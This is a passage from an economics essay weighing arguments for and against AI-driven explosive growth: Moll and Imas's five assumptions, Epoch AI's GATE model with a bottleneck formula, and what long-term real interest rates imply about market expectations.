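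The two findings can both be true because they concern different disagreements. Cunningham compares published forecasts from two camps, while the survey result is about disagreement among economists. Economists may disagree with AI researchers mainly about the technology, even if they disagree with each other mainly about its effects.

### The case against 10% growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding, and that a textbook growth model can turn this into double-digit growth. If machines can replace workers, a shortage of labour no longer limits output. But they consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. In their view, growth above 10% needs five assumptions to hold at once:

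1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks using AI don't destroy much of the value created.
5. AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The second assumption fails if spending shifts to whatever is still scarce, as it did from software to haircuts in the earlier example. Land and raw materials might stay scarce, and so might "relational goods", which people value partly because another person provides them.

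A list like this can make fast growth look less likely than it is, because the five assumptions are not independent. AI good enough to automate the whole economy quickly could probably automate research too. If each assumption had a 70% chance, all five would hold only 17% of the time under independence, but more often if some made others more likely.

Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about the level of income before the growth rate. Growth of only 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, reaching the same level would take 6.1% a year for the next ten. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years. Looking at levels is a good check on careless forecasts, but a level can be startling and still possible. China's output rose more than fifteenfold between 1980 and 2010, although largely through adopting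 technology that already existed.

### The case for it

The best-developed opposing case comes from GATE, a model of AI automation built at Epoch AI. In the model, investment in chips and AI research lets AI do more kinds of work. The AI systems add to the labour force, and part of their output is invested in more computing power. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks, and that exceeding 30% growth requires automating about 50% to 70% of tasks.

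GATE includes the bottlenecks that worry Moll and Imas, in the form of tasks that people still have to do. A simplified version with labour alone shows why they may not prevent fast growth. Suppose output combines many tasks, and a parameter ρ sets how easily plenty of one makes up for a lack of another. GATE uses ρ = −0.65, which means not very easily. If AI labour becomes unlimited in a fraction f of tasks, and all the workers move to the rest, output can rise by a factor of at most:

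(1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ) = (1 − f)^(−2.54)

| Share of tasks automated | Limit on output (start = 1) | Yearly growth if reached in 5 years | In 10 years | In 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 5.5% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 20% | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 5.8 | 42% | 19% | 12% |

The bottlenecks limit output, but the limit is high enough to allow years of very fast growth before output reaches it. The speed of automation therefore matters more than whether some tasks are hard to automate. With Acemoglu's figure of 4.6% of tasks automated in ten years, this formula gives growth of at most 1.2% a year, which supports Cunningham's view that much of the argument is about AI. If workers could not change tasks at all, automating 30% of tasks would raise output by at most 73%, or 5.6% a year over ten years.

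Potlogea and Ho tried to lower GATE's growth projections in similar ways. They assumed that workers can't change tasks, that investors are uncertain how far automation can go, and that AI developers capture only part of the value they create. With all three changes, growth in the model was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks. GATE also assumes no growth in total factor productivity, so its growth reaches double digits without Moll and Imas's fifth assumption.

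It does much less to support the first and third. GATE counts a task as automated once AI can do it, even if firms haven't yet switched. It also sets investment at whatever level is best for a typical household, which for AI in 2025 came to $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and far more than companies actually spent. The standard version predicted world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely.

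GATE is thus a stronger argument that explosive growth shouldn't be ruled out than that Moll and Imas are wrong about the next 10 to 15 years. According to Cunningham, GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Potlogea and Ho recommend only moderate confidence, and object mainly to people who put the chance of 30% growth this century below 1% or above 99%.

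### What interest rates imply

Government bonds are a far larger market than any of these, and they look up to 30 years ahead. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. In the standard theory:

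1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is growth in consumption per person, ρ now stands for people's impatience, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as they get richer. With ρ at 0.5% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 2.5%, and growth of 30% gives about 31%.

Expecting AI to kill everyone should have a similar effect, because there is little point in saving for a future that may not come. Winning a bet on extinction would be worthless, but someone who expects it can still gain by borrowing and spending now.

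Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real interest rates have tended to be higher where people expected faster growth. But in early 2023 the US government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of only about 1.5%. They concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI, good or bad, within those 30 years.

Low interest rates are strong evidence that markets don't see fast growth as nearly certain, but much weaker evidence against their giving it a modest chance. Suppose growth is 2% for 20 years and then has some chance of jumping to 30% for the next ten. A 30-year bond is worth most to its owner if the jump never comes, so its price mostly reflects the outcome in which growth stays at 2%.

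| Chance of the jump | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 4.6% |
| 80% | 7.1% |
| 100% | 11.1% |

A 20% chance of explosive growth would add only 0.7 percentage points to real interest rates, which other influences could easily hide. The 30-year real rate rose by about one point between early 2023 and 2025, but central banks were fighting inflation and governments were borrowing heavily. Spending on data centres can also push rates up now, regardless of what investors expect for the 2040s.

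Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi ran a more direct test in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple theory, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome. This surprising result is evidence against the idea that each release made investors expect a boom, but there were few releases, and other news also moved bond prices in those weeks.

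The theory may be too simple. It assumes everyone shares in the growth, but workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would push interest rates down even if they also expected output to grow rapidly. New goods could also keep an extra dollar valuable to people even after they became much richer, so rates would rise less than the formula implies. And if the market is wrong, the error would be slow to correct. An investor sure of a boom in the 2040s could bet against 30-year bonds today, but might have to pay to hold that position for years before other investors agreed.
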